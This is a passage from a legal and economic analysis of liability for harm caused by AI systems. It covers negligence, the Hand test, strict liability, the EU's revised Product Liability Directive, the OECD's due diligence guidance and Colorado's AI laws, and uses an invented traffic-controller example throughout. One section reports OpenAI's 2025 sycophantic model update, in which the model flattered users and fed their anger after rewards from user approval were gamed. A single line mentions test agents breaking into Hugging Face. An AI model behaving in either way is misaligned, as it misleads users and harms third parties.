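A firm can be liable in negligence even if it could not have foreseen the exact accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because the workers could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though they could not have expected an explosion.

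In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that a ship's operators did not have to pay for a fire they could not reasonably have foreseen. The ship had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, welding work set the oil alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The operators could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge found that they could not reasonably have known it would burn on water.

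The outcome therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. The designer of any traffic controller can foresee that something will go wrong with the traffic, but cannot foresee that lorries will fill a particular street in March. A sensible description is one the designer could have acted on, such as a rise in one district's emissions. Described that way, the harm to South was foreseeable.

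### The Hand test

Almost any harm is foreseeable if remote possibilities count, so courts also have to decide how likely a harm must be before a firm has to guard against it. The best-known answer comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man employed to look after it was away. Hand compared the burden of taking care (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). On his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent when

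B < P × L

Suppose that testing the traffic controller by district and correcting its objective would cost the developer €200,000 and eliminate the risk to South. The loss, L, is €2 million. The developer has to estimate P before it sells the controller. The table shows what happens if the developer skips the precaution and the harm occurs.

| Estimated chance of the harm | Expected loss (P × L) | Cost of care (B) | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
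|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €600,000 | €200,000 | Developer pays €2 million | Developer pays €2 million |
| 5% | €100,000 | €200,000 | Developer pays nothing | Developer pays €2 million |

The two rules give different results only when the chance is below 10%, which makes the expected loss less than the cost of care. South's residents lose the same amount in both rows.

Most precautions reduce the chance of harm without eliminating it, so the test should count only the reduction. If spending the €200,000 would cut the chance from 30% to 22%, it would prevent €160,000 of harm on average, and the developer could reasonably decline to take the precaution.

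The result at 5% also assumes that the developer pays for all its care at once. Suppose instead that a first look at the simulator's figures for each district would cost €5,000, and that the developer would spend the other €195,000 only if they showed a problem. It would spend the larger sum one time in 20, so the plan would cost €14,750 on average. That is far less than €100,000, so even at 5% the developer would be negligent if it skipped the first look.

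The Privy Council reasoned in much this way when other victims of the Sydney fire brought their own case, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967). This time the evidence showed that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. The court held the operators liable because stopping the leak would have cost them nothing. A firm can ignore a small risk only if it has a good reason, such as the expense of removing it.

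Hand's formula is less precise than it looks, because nobody knows the true value of P. American judges usually tell juries to ask what a reasonable person would have done, not to apply a formula. Jurors also estimate the risk after the harm has happened, when it seems more likely. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and asked others, who were told that a flood had occurred, whether the city was negligent for not paying. Three-quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost, but a majority of those judging afterwards found the city negligent. Under negligence, firms may therefore have to pay for some risks that they reasonably ignored.

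### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Warnings can be unclear when a firm is deciding whether to release a system. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

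The company trains its models with several reward signals, each of which scores answers for a desired quality, such as correctness or safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer, but people sometimes give one to an answer that merely agrees with them.

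Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy. Managers weighed the good results against the testers' concerns and decided to launch.

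The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy and to make sure it could block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics are good.

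The general kind of harm was clearly foreseeable. The company had discussed it, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, had found that people sometimes prefer a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. The company lacked a good estimate of how likely this update was to cause that harm. But with hundreds of millions of users, even a small chance of harm would have justified one more test.

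The good results from the trial are also weaker evidence of care than they seem. OpenAI had added users' approval to the model's objective and then used approval to judge the outcome. If approval is a poor measure of answer quality, a test that relies on it will miss the flaw that training introduced.

The testers' doubts are harder to assess. They look important now because something did go wrong, but OpenAI does not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers feel uneasy before most launches, a vague doubt is a weak warning. The account is also OpenAI's own and identifies nobody who was injured, so it is not enough to establish whether OpenAI would have been liable to anyone. It does show that "could not have foreseen" may mean only that nobody had made a test for a problem the staff already knew about.

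### Defects in design

Product liability law focuses on the product a firm sold rather than on the firm's conduct. Wei Jiang, a professor at Emory University's business school, thinks this approach suits AI that follows its instructions too literally. In *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she describes a system that stopped all the trains when researchers asked it to design a railway network with the lowest possible risk of collisions. She suggests basing liability on outcomes instead of intent, so that firms have a reason to test their systems under unusual conditions.

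Jiang's examples come mostly from financial law, where offences such as market manipulation require intent. They are good reasons to drop that requirement, since an AI system lacks intent and its owner may lack it too. But negligence doesn't require intent either, so the examples give less support to making a careful firm pay. Jiang also limits her proposal to harm that "could arise with certain probability", which makes liability depend partly on foresight again.

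American law on product design contains a similar compromise. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many US courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and not using it made the product not reasonably safe. Victims have to show that a better design was available, but not how the company came to choose its own.

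The obvious alternative for the traffic controller is a rule that no district may get worse, which would raise the total by 4 tonnes. Whether that increase is reasonable depends on what the court adds up. South lost €2 million from 20 extra tonnes, or €100,000 a tonne. If a tonne does equal damage everywhere, the safer design spares South €2 million in damage but leaves North with 24 more tonnes than the original design would, which do €2.4 million in damage. A court that simply added these amounts would reject the safer design and repeat the designers' choice. The Hand test has the same weakness if a court counts North's missed gain as a cost of care.

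South can fairly reply that the safer design injures nobody, because with the extra rule North's emissions are 44 tonnes, still below its original 50. The law normally measures an injury against the victim's position beforehand, and doesn't let a defendant subtract what other people gained from it.

The makers of the health-spending software would have found it harder to defend their design, because Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a better target was readily available.

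Lawyers often class design-defect claims as strict liability, but the risk-utility test for a defective design is close to negligence, since it covers only foreseeable risks and weighs a precaution's costs against its benefits. A firm that could not have foreseen a harm would usually not be liable under either. US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a Character.AI chatbot to go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

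### The economic case for each rule

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In his model, both rules can make firms equally careful. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of causing €2 million of harm, which only a €200,000 precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would buy the precaution rather than face an expected bill of €600,000. It would also buy it under negligence, because doing so frees it from liability. If the chance of harm is 5%, the expected harm is only €100,000, so the developer would not buy the precaution under either rule. Strict liability would then make the developer bear the loss instead of the victim, but would not prevent it.

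This comparison assumes that courts can tell which precautions were worth taking, which is doubtful when a system was given the wrong objective, because the missing precaution may be a question that nobody thought to ask. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to identify that question. The developer knows the most about its system and will save money by finding the problem before it causes harm. This is the best argument for making firms pay for harm they did not foresee, because what a firm foresees depends partly on how hard it looks. The argument does not apply to harm that a firm could not have foreseen however hard it looked.

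Shavell also considered how much of a risky activity firms will undertake. Suppose a carefully built controller still has a 2% chance of causing a €2 million loss in each new city, or €40,000 of harm on average. The developer makes a profit of €30,000 on each sale. Under negligence, the developer ignores the €40,000 because it has taken proper care and so is not liable. Under strict liability, it sells the controller only if the city will pay at least €10,000 more, so only cities that gain enough to justify the higher price will buy it.

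This advantage matters most when the victims had no part in the sale, like South's residents. Customers who understand a product's risks can refuse to buy it or demand a lower price, which already gives firms some reason to reduce those risks. Negligence has an advantage when victims can reduce the risk themselves, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful. The shop owner in the mock-jury experiment could have backed up his records, while South's residents could do little except move. However, the law can also reduce a careless victim's award under strict liability, which weakens this argument for negligence.

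Strict liability works less well if the developer can't afford to pay for the harm it causes, which Shavell calls the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article of that name. Suppose a small developer could pay at most €800,000 in damages, and a €200,000 precaution would cut the chance of a €2 million loss from 30% to 10%. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents €400,000 of harm on average. But it lowers the developer's expected damages by only €160,000, which is less than it costs, so the developer has a financial reason to skip it.

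| | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 30% of €800,000 = €240,000 | €200,000 + 10% of €800,000 = €280,000 | Skips it |
| Negligence | 30% of €800,000 = €240,000 | €200,000 | Takes it |

Negligence gives the developer a stronger reason to take care here, because taking care removes its whole liability, while under strict liability it removes only part. If the developer had even less money, neither rule would persuade it to take care. Strict liability therefore works best when the law also requires insurance or when a larger company would cover the small one's damages.

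The most common objection to strict liability is that it will discourage useful inventions. A firm that has to pay for all the harm its product does, but receives only part of the benefit, may abandon worthwhile products. The developer in the invented city, for example, collects a fee that may not reflect the value of North's cleaner air. But the evidence from other industries is mixed. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that higher liability costs were generally associated with more innovation among US manufacturers, and with less only when the costs were very high.

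The danger may be greater further up the supply chain. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studied US companies that sold plastics for medical implants and suddenly faced a much higher risk of lawsuits. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although these companies only supplied the material. A firm that provides a general-purpose AI model to thousands of small developers is in a similar position. It may earn very little from a customer whose product could expose it to a large claim, and it can refuse to supply that customer.

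Strict liability still seems the better rule for systems like the traffic controller, where the victims had no choice and the developer could have discovered the problem. It is harder to justify for a supplier that can't see what its customers are building.

### Software under the EU's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, applies a form of strict liability to software from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The new directive lists software as a product and treats whoever develops it as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

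An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove carelessness, so taking care does not by itself excuse the manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A product is not defective merely because a better one is released later.

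This definition fits a misspecified objective fairly well. People who live beside a road are probably entitled to expect that new traffic software won't raise their district's emissions by 40%. The developer could reply that safety expectations concern crashes, and that the city asked only for lower total emissions. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

The European Union also made defects easier to prove. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and in certain situations the court must presume that part of the claim is true. The table applies these presumptions to South.

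| Situation | What the court presumes | Use to South's residents |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Helps if the developer withholds its figures for each district |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | A defect | Helps only if such a rule exists |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | A defect | Unlikely to help, since the controller did what its designers built it to do |
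| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage | Could link lung disease to the extra fumes |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Helps if experts can't trace the controller's decisions |

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*. It depends on the state of knowledge worldwide, rather than on what the company itself knew. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the same defence in the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time.

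The defence would therefore fail in most of the cases of misspecified objectives described so far. The makers of the health software could not have relied on it, even if they had never read the research on unequal spending, because that research was already available. The traffic developer's own simulator would have revealed the problem. The defence might succeed for a general-purpose model that developed a harmful tendency nobody had seen before. But the relevant period includes any time the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance because it can still send out updates. A developer that keeps this control can't rely on its ignorance at launch once researchers have learned how to find the defect.

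The directive thus divides unforeseen harms in a way that neither rule in the Hand example does. If the chance of harm was 5% and a full check was not worth its price, the developer still pays for a defective product unless nobody could have found the defect.

### Losses and defendants the directive leaves out

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. South's residents could claim for illness and the wages they lost because of it. They probably could not claim for the fall in their houses' value, since the fumes had not damaged the buildings. A job applicant rejected by biased software would usually have no claim, nor would an English student who received too low a grade. Many of the harms that AI objectives cause fall outside the directive's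 categories.

It also mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. A company that merely uses someone else's system is liable under it only if the company substantially changes the system and puts it into service again. South's residents would therefore have to sue the operating company under ordinary national law, and would normally need to prove fault.

### Uneven national laws

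The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A controller that a city installed a month earlier stays under the old law. Each of the 27 member states must also write the directive into its own law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer review by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and there was no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

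Germany has since passed its law, which appeared in the official gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament.

If a state misses the deadline, victims there may have to wait for the new rights. EU directives bind governments, so a person can't normally rely on one directly in a lawsuit against a company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

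States generally may not make the directive's rules stricter or more lenient, but they have some freedom over the development risk defence, which protects companies from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, so companies there will pay for these defects. Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering, so a developer could be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same flaw. Hungary limits it for medicines. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden also propose to make it easier for victims to use the presumption that applies when proof is difficult, although the directive does not expressly allow this.

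### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. According to a document in the Council of the EU's records, the Commission's reason was that AI's complexity and opacity can make it too difficult or expensive for victims to identify the liable person and prove a case. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output.

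The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked why AI companies should be different. She wants a law that also covers the development and testing of AI.

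Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. She accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He also pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

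The German conservative Axel Voss included liability requirements in his proposal for an international inspection regime, so the division was not entirely along party lines. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability law. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate it, told Tech Policy Press that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. Kokalari's worry about competitors is more serious, but rules for the EU market also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell there. The rules could still burden small European firms more than large companies, which can spread their legal costs over far more customers.

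Van Sparrentak's comparison is partly out of date, because from 9 December a company that sells defective software in the EU will be liable for injuries much as the maker of a charger is. But she is right about testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in OpenAI's internal tests, so they were probably not on the market in the directive's sense. The directive also compensates only natural persons, and Hugging Face is a company.

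Bringing back the AI Liability Directive would help people whose losses fall outside the product rules, including rejected job applicants and anyone with a claim against a deployer. It would make negligence easier to prove, but victims would still have to show that someone was at fault, so a careful firm would not have to pay for harm it could not have foreseen. The proposal left the decision on whether to impose strict liability on operators of AI systems to a later review.

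## What due diligence on an objective requires, and what it excuses

A firm that wants to show it was careful can point to its *due diligence*, its continuing process for finding, preventing, tracking and repairing harms connected with its activities. The most detailed account for AI is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The guidance covers harm a company may do to other people, whether or not the company would lose money by it. Companies' existing risk management usually covers risks to themselves, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

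### Whom the guidance addresses

The OECD sorts companies into three groups. Suppliers provide what developers need, such as data, computing power and money. The second group designs, builds, tests, releases or runs AI systems, and the third uses them in its own business, as a bank might. One company may belong to all three. Suppliers include firms that develop metrics, so a consultancy that sold the invented city's developer a way of scoring emissions would have its own duties.

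The developer of the traffic controller belongs to the second group. The operating company probably does too, because it runs the system for a customer, although, like the third group, it did not build the software. The city government belongs to none of the groups because the guidance is for companies.

The guidance is also voluntary. The OECD keeps it separate from legal liability and warns companies not to treat it as a guide to obeying the law. South's residents could still complain to a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about a company's conduct and offers mediation. Governments that support the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies run these offices. A contact point has to publish a final statement and may make recommendations, but it can't order anyone to pay.

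### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The OECD distinguishes three kinds of involvement and illustrates each with a fictional company.

| Involvement | Meaning | The OECD's example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own activities do the harm | A company trains a generative model on users' private data without properly informing them, and the data leak out in the model's answers | Stop or prevent the harm, and repair it |
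| Contributing | It does the harm together with others, or substantially helps or encourages somebody else to do it | A company sells software for monitoring workers to a firm with a record of union busting, which uses it to dismiss organisers | Stop or prevent its own part, repair that part, and press the other party to change |
| Being directly linked | A business partner does the harm, and the company's products, services or operations connect it to that harm | A company buys images for a cancer detector from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from labelling them | Press the partner to prevent or reduce the harm |

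A company can be one of the causes of a harm without contributing to it in this sense. In a variation on the second example, the same company gives its monitoring software to a university for a study of productivity, and the university also uses it to watch its staff without their consent. The software is as necessary to the harm as before, but the OECD thinks the supplier did not substantially facilitate it, because the stated use was unlikely to hurt anyone and the customer gave no cause for suspicion. Whether a company contributed to a harm looks like a purely factual question, but the answer depends partly on foresight, which is also one of the conditions for blame.

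The traffic developer would count as contributing to the harm, because its controller moved traffic into South when the customer used it exactly as intended, and the developer had built in no safeguard. The operating company contributed by running the controller. An investor in the developer would probably be only directly linked to the harm. But the OECD warns that a linked company can become a contributing one if it keeps dealing with a harmful partner without acting on the harm, so an investor who had seen South's figures would have to act on them.

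### The six steps in the invented city

The OECD's due diligence framework has six steps, which companies should repeat for as long as they are involved with a system. The first is to build responsible conduct into policies and management, which mostly means deciding who has to raise difficult questions. The developer would name somebody to approve the objective and record why the designers chose the citywide total. The operating company would name somebody authorized to switch off the controller. The OECD also recommends incentives that fit the policy, so the operating company should not accept a fee that depends only on the citywide total.

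The second step is to identify and assess possible harms, and here the developer would question its proxy. The OECD suggests testing the metrics a company uses to measure risk and reviewing "construct validation", which means checking whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure. Total emissions pass that check if the city wants to slow climate change, but not if it wants everyone to breathe cleaner air. The developer would then run its simulator by district and find 20 tonnes in North and 70 in South. Before the launch, it would also consult residents of both districts, who might know something the simulator leaves out, such as a school beside the road that would take the extra lorries.

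Companies that can't deal with every problem at once should start with the most serious. The OECD judges this by how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches, how reversible it is and how likely it is. South's extra pollution would rank high, because it affects half the city's people, may cause lasting illness and appears in the developer's own forecast. The operating company doesn't own the simulator, but it could ask the developer what risks it had found and how it had tested for them. If the developer refused to answer, the operating company could turn to outside studies while continuing to press for answers.

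In the third step, the companies stop, prevent or reduce the harm. The developer would add the rule that no district may get worse and accept a total of 94 tonnes. If the city government insisted on 90, the developer could argue against it, ask for a limit in the contract or, as a last resort, refuse the sale. The guidance doesn't determine which total is right, because companies may also weigh a system's benefits when they choose a remedy, and North's cleaner air is a benefit. If South's readings started to rise, the operating company would warn the city and propose returning to the old signal timings until the developer corrected the objective. The OECD accepts that a long contract can make a harmful activity hard to stop, but it expects a plan for stopping it.

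The fourth step, tracking the results, is the most likely to catch goal misgeneralization. In the roadworks example, the early results would look fine and the trouble would start later. The operating company would therefore compare each district's monthly readings with the forecast. It would also send the readings to the developer, which could check whether its controllers were doing the same thing in other cities.

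The fifth step is to tell people. The two companies would publish the forecast and the readings for each district, explain why they chose the objective, and warn South's residents directly of any rise. The OECD lets companies protect commercial secrets, but they would find it hard to argue that soot levels in a street are a commercial secret.

The last step is repair. A company that caused or contributed to a harm should try to put people in the position they would be in if it had never happened. For South, this could mean compensation for the €2 million, medical care, an apology and a change to the controller. The OECD expects a company whose own activities cause a harm to repair it even if the company took every earlier step properly, although a supplier that had no reason to expect the harm might not count as contributing to it. Good due diligence therefore does much more to excuse a company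 from blame than from repairing the harm.

These expectations are also flexible. The OECD calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", and adjusts it to a company's size, its involvement and the severity of the harm. This approach suits a company trying to improve its suppliers' working conditions over several years. It suits a misspecified objective less well, because a developer can sometimes correct one in an afternoon. An assurance that the developer's procedures were improving would do little to help South's residents.

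### The OECD's reasons and its critics

All the OECD's member countries, 17 other governments and the EU backed the guidance. Abelson and Bijelic (2026) explain in *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* that companies face a surge of laws, codes and voluntary frameworks that define risk management differently. The OECD lists the matching provisions of other frameworks beside each step, so a company can see how the same work satisfies several frameworks. Abelson and Bijelic also argue that responsible companies earn trust, which gives them a competitive edge. This incentive is weak when the people harmed are not the customers, as in the invented city, where the customer was the government and a total of 90 tonnes was good news for it.

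In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, welcomes the six steps but complains that the guidance does not list AI's many harms with examples, deal with governments as users of AI, or state plainly where other laws and standards fall short. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, reports that the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD also objected to the missing list. The OECD says it chose what it calls a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the guidance would not go out of date.

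If there were a list, some companies would check only what was on it. But a few detailed examples would have helped designers notice misspecified objectives, which are easy to overlook because the system appears to work. From a page on the health-spending algorithm, designers could have learned to ask whether the number they predict matches the system's purpose, and that lesson is unlikely to go out of date.

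The complaint about governments is more serious. The guidance makes recommendations only for companies, and mentions a welfare system that wrongly cuts off thousands of families only to illustrate a harm that reaches many people. The Dutch tax authority and Ofqual chose their own objectives, but neither would have fit into any of the three groups. States have due diligence duties under human rights law, but an official looking for practical steps would have to borrow the ones for companies.

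The OECD's tables support the third complaint. For the first five steps, they list matching provisions from the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They list none for repair. A company could therefore follow all three closely and still do nothing to repair the loss to South's residents.

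### Binding duties in the European Union

The AI Act makes some of these steps compulsory for *high-risk* systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit. A provider (the Act's term for a developer) must manage risks throughout a system's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics defined beforehand. Defining the metrics first stops a provider from choosing a test that suits the system after seeing the results. But the provider can still choose the wrong metric. A traffic controller would pass, for example, if its provider chose total emissions as the metric.

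The Act also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm those groups may suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs. A benefits office that scored applications as the Dutch tax authority did would have to make this assessment.

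The 2024 Act would probably not require an impact assessment for the traffic controller. For road traffic, the high-risk category covers only safety components, which are roughly parts whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that times signals to lower emissions may not be one. Even if it were, the Act exempts critical infrastructure, including road traffic, from the assessment. The invented city's government and its operating company would not have to ask in advance which district might be worse off.

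None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, is 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the EU delayed the duties because the technical standards, the assessment systems and the European Commission's guidelines were not ready.

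Because of the delay, the revised Product Liability Directive takes effect almost a year before the first of the high-risk duties that were meant to accompany it. Until those duties apply, a victim can't point to a breach of them to make a court presume a defect.

One of the amendments should make due diligence easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU extended the legal basis for using certain personal data to detect bias. Comparing results across groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the spending algorithm's bias only because they had patients' race as well as their health records.

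The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, is closer to the OECD's framework. It requires large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and much of their supply chain. Unlike the AI Act, it also requires them to repair harm they caused, alone or jointly. But early in 2026 the EU narrowed it. The threshold for EU companies rose from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. The duties now start in July 2029. The EU also removed the common rules on civil liability, so victims will have to rely on national law.

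The traffic developer would almost certainly be too small for this directive to cover. Even a very large developer could argue that most harm from its software falls outside the directive, which extends to the companies that distribute a product but not to the customers who use it.

### Colorado's bargain

Neither EU law offers firms a *safe harbour*, which would shield them from liability if they took certain due diligence steps. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) included a limited version. The law applied to AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about jobs, health care, housing and similar matters. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact by traits such as race, age, sex or disability.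 The law would not have helped South's residents, who lost out because of where they lived, but it could have covered software like the spending algorithm.

Most deployers would have had to write an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a major change. The assessment would have had to cover the system's purpose, the foreseeable risks of discrimination and what the deployer had done about them, the data, the metrics for judging performance, and the monitoring after launch. These deployers would also have had to carry out a separate annual review to check that the system was not discriminating.

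In return, firms got two protections. If a firm had met the law's requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A firm that had broken the law had a defence if it could prove that it had discovered the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, had corrected it, and had otherwise followed a recognised risk framework such as NIST's.

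The safe harbour was narrow, because both protections applied only in cases that the attorney general brought to enforce the new duty this law created. No one else could enforce that duty. A rejected job applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law would have faced neither protection.

No firm ever used it. The law firm Davis Polk says that Colorado delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and that in April the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before the law took effect, so there is no experience to show whether Colorado's bargain would have led firms to take care or only to produce documents.

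The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. It drops the express duty of care and the impact assessments, and focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for human review. It also replaces the old defence with a grace period, usually 60 days, for firms to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them. The old defence rewarded firms for finding their own mistakes, but the grace period also helps firms that wait for the state to find them.

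### A full defence, evidence of care, or nothing

Courts in common-law countries generally treat compliance with regulations or industry custom as evidence of care but not proof, so a firm can follow both and still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand, the judge who later proposed the Hand test, still held these owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. On this reasoning, the makers of the spending algorithm could not have defended themselves merely by showing that everyone else predicted costs.

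Careful procedures count for less under strict liability. Under the EU's revised directive, a manufacturer of a defective product can escape liability if a legal requirement caused the defect, but not merely by meeting all the requirements. Under the official commentary on the UN Guiding Principles, a company's due diligence should help it answer legal claims, but the company should not assume that this will fully absolve it.

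Suppose the law requires the traffic developer to complete an assessment form that has no question about districts. A test by district would cost another €20,000 and lead the developer to correct the objective. Without the test, there is a 30% chance that South loses €2 million, an expected loss of €600,000. Assume the residents sue whenever this happens.

| What the completed form buys | Developer's expected damages without the test | Does the €20,000 test save it money? |
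|---|---|---|
| A full defence | €0 | No |
| Evidence that halves the chance of losing in court | €300,000 | Yes |
| Nothing | €600,000 | Yes |

With a full defence, the developer has no financial reason to do more than the form requires. This would not matter if the form included a question about districts. The choice therefore depends on who is more likely to think of the right question, the official who writes the form or the developer who knows the system. For misspecified objectives it will usually be the developer, because the omissions differ from one system to the next.

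### What a defence rewards

There is still a good argument for giving firms some protection, because a company that looks for harm creates evidence against itself. If the developer's files contain a forecast of 70 tonnes for South, the residents' lawyers can use it to prove that the company knew, while a company that never ran the forecast can plead ignorance. A defence for firms that look for harm and act on what they find would offset this disadvantage.

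Under Colorado's 2024 law, running a system only to test it for discrimination did not itself count as discrimination. The law also kept assessments that firms gave to the attorney general out of the public records. But a firm had to fix a violation, not just describe it, to use the law's defence.

Firms also need to know in advance how much care is enough. A jury judging in hindsight may find even a careful developer negligent. A legal standard set beforehand protects against this, and it helps small firms most, since they can't afford the damages if they guess wrong.

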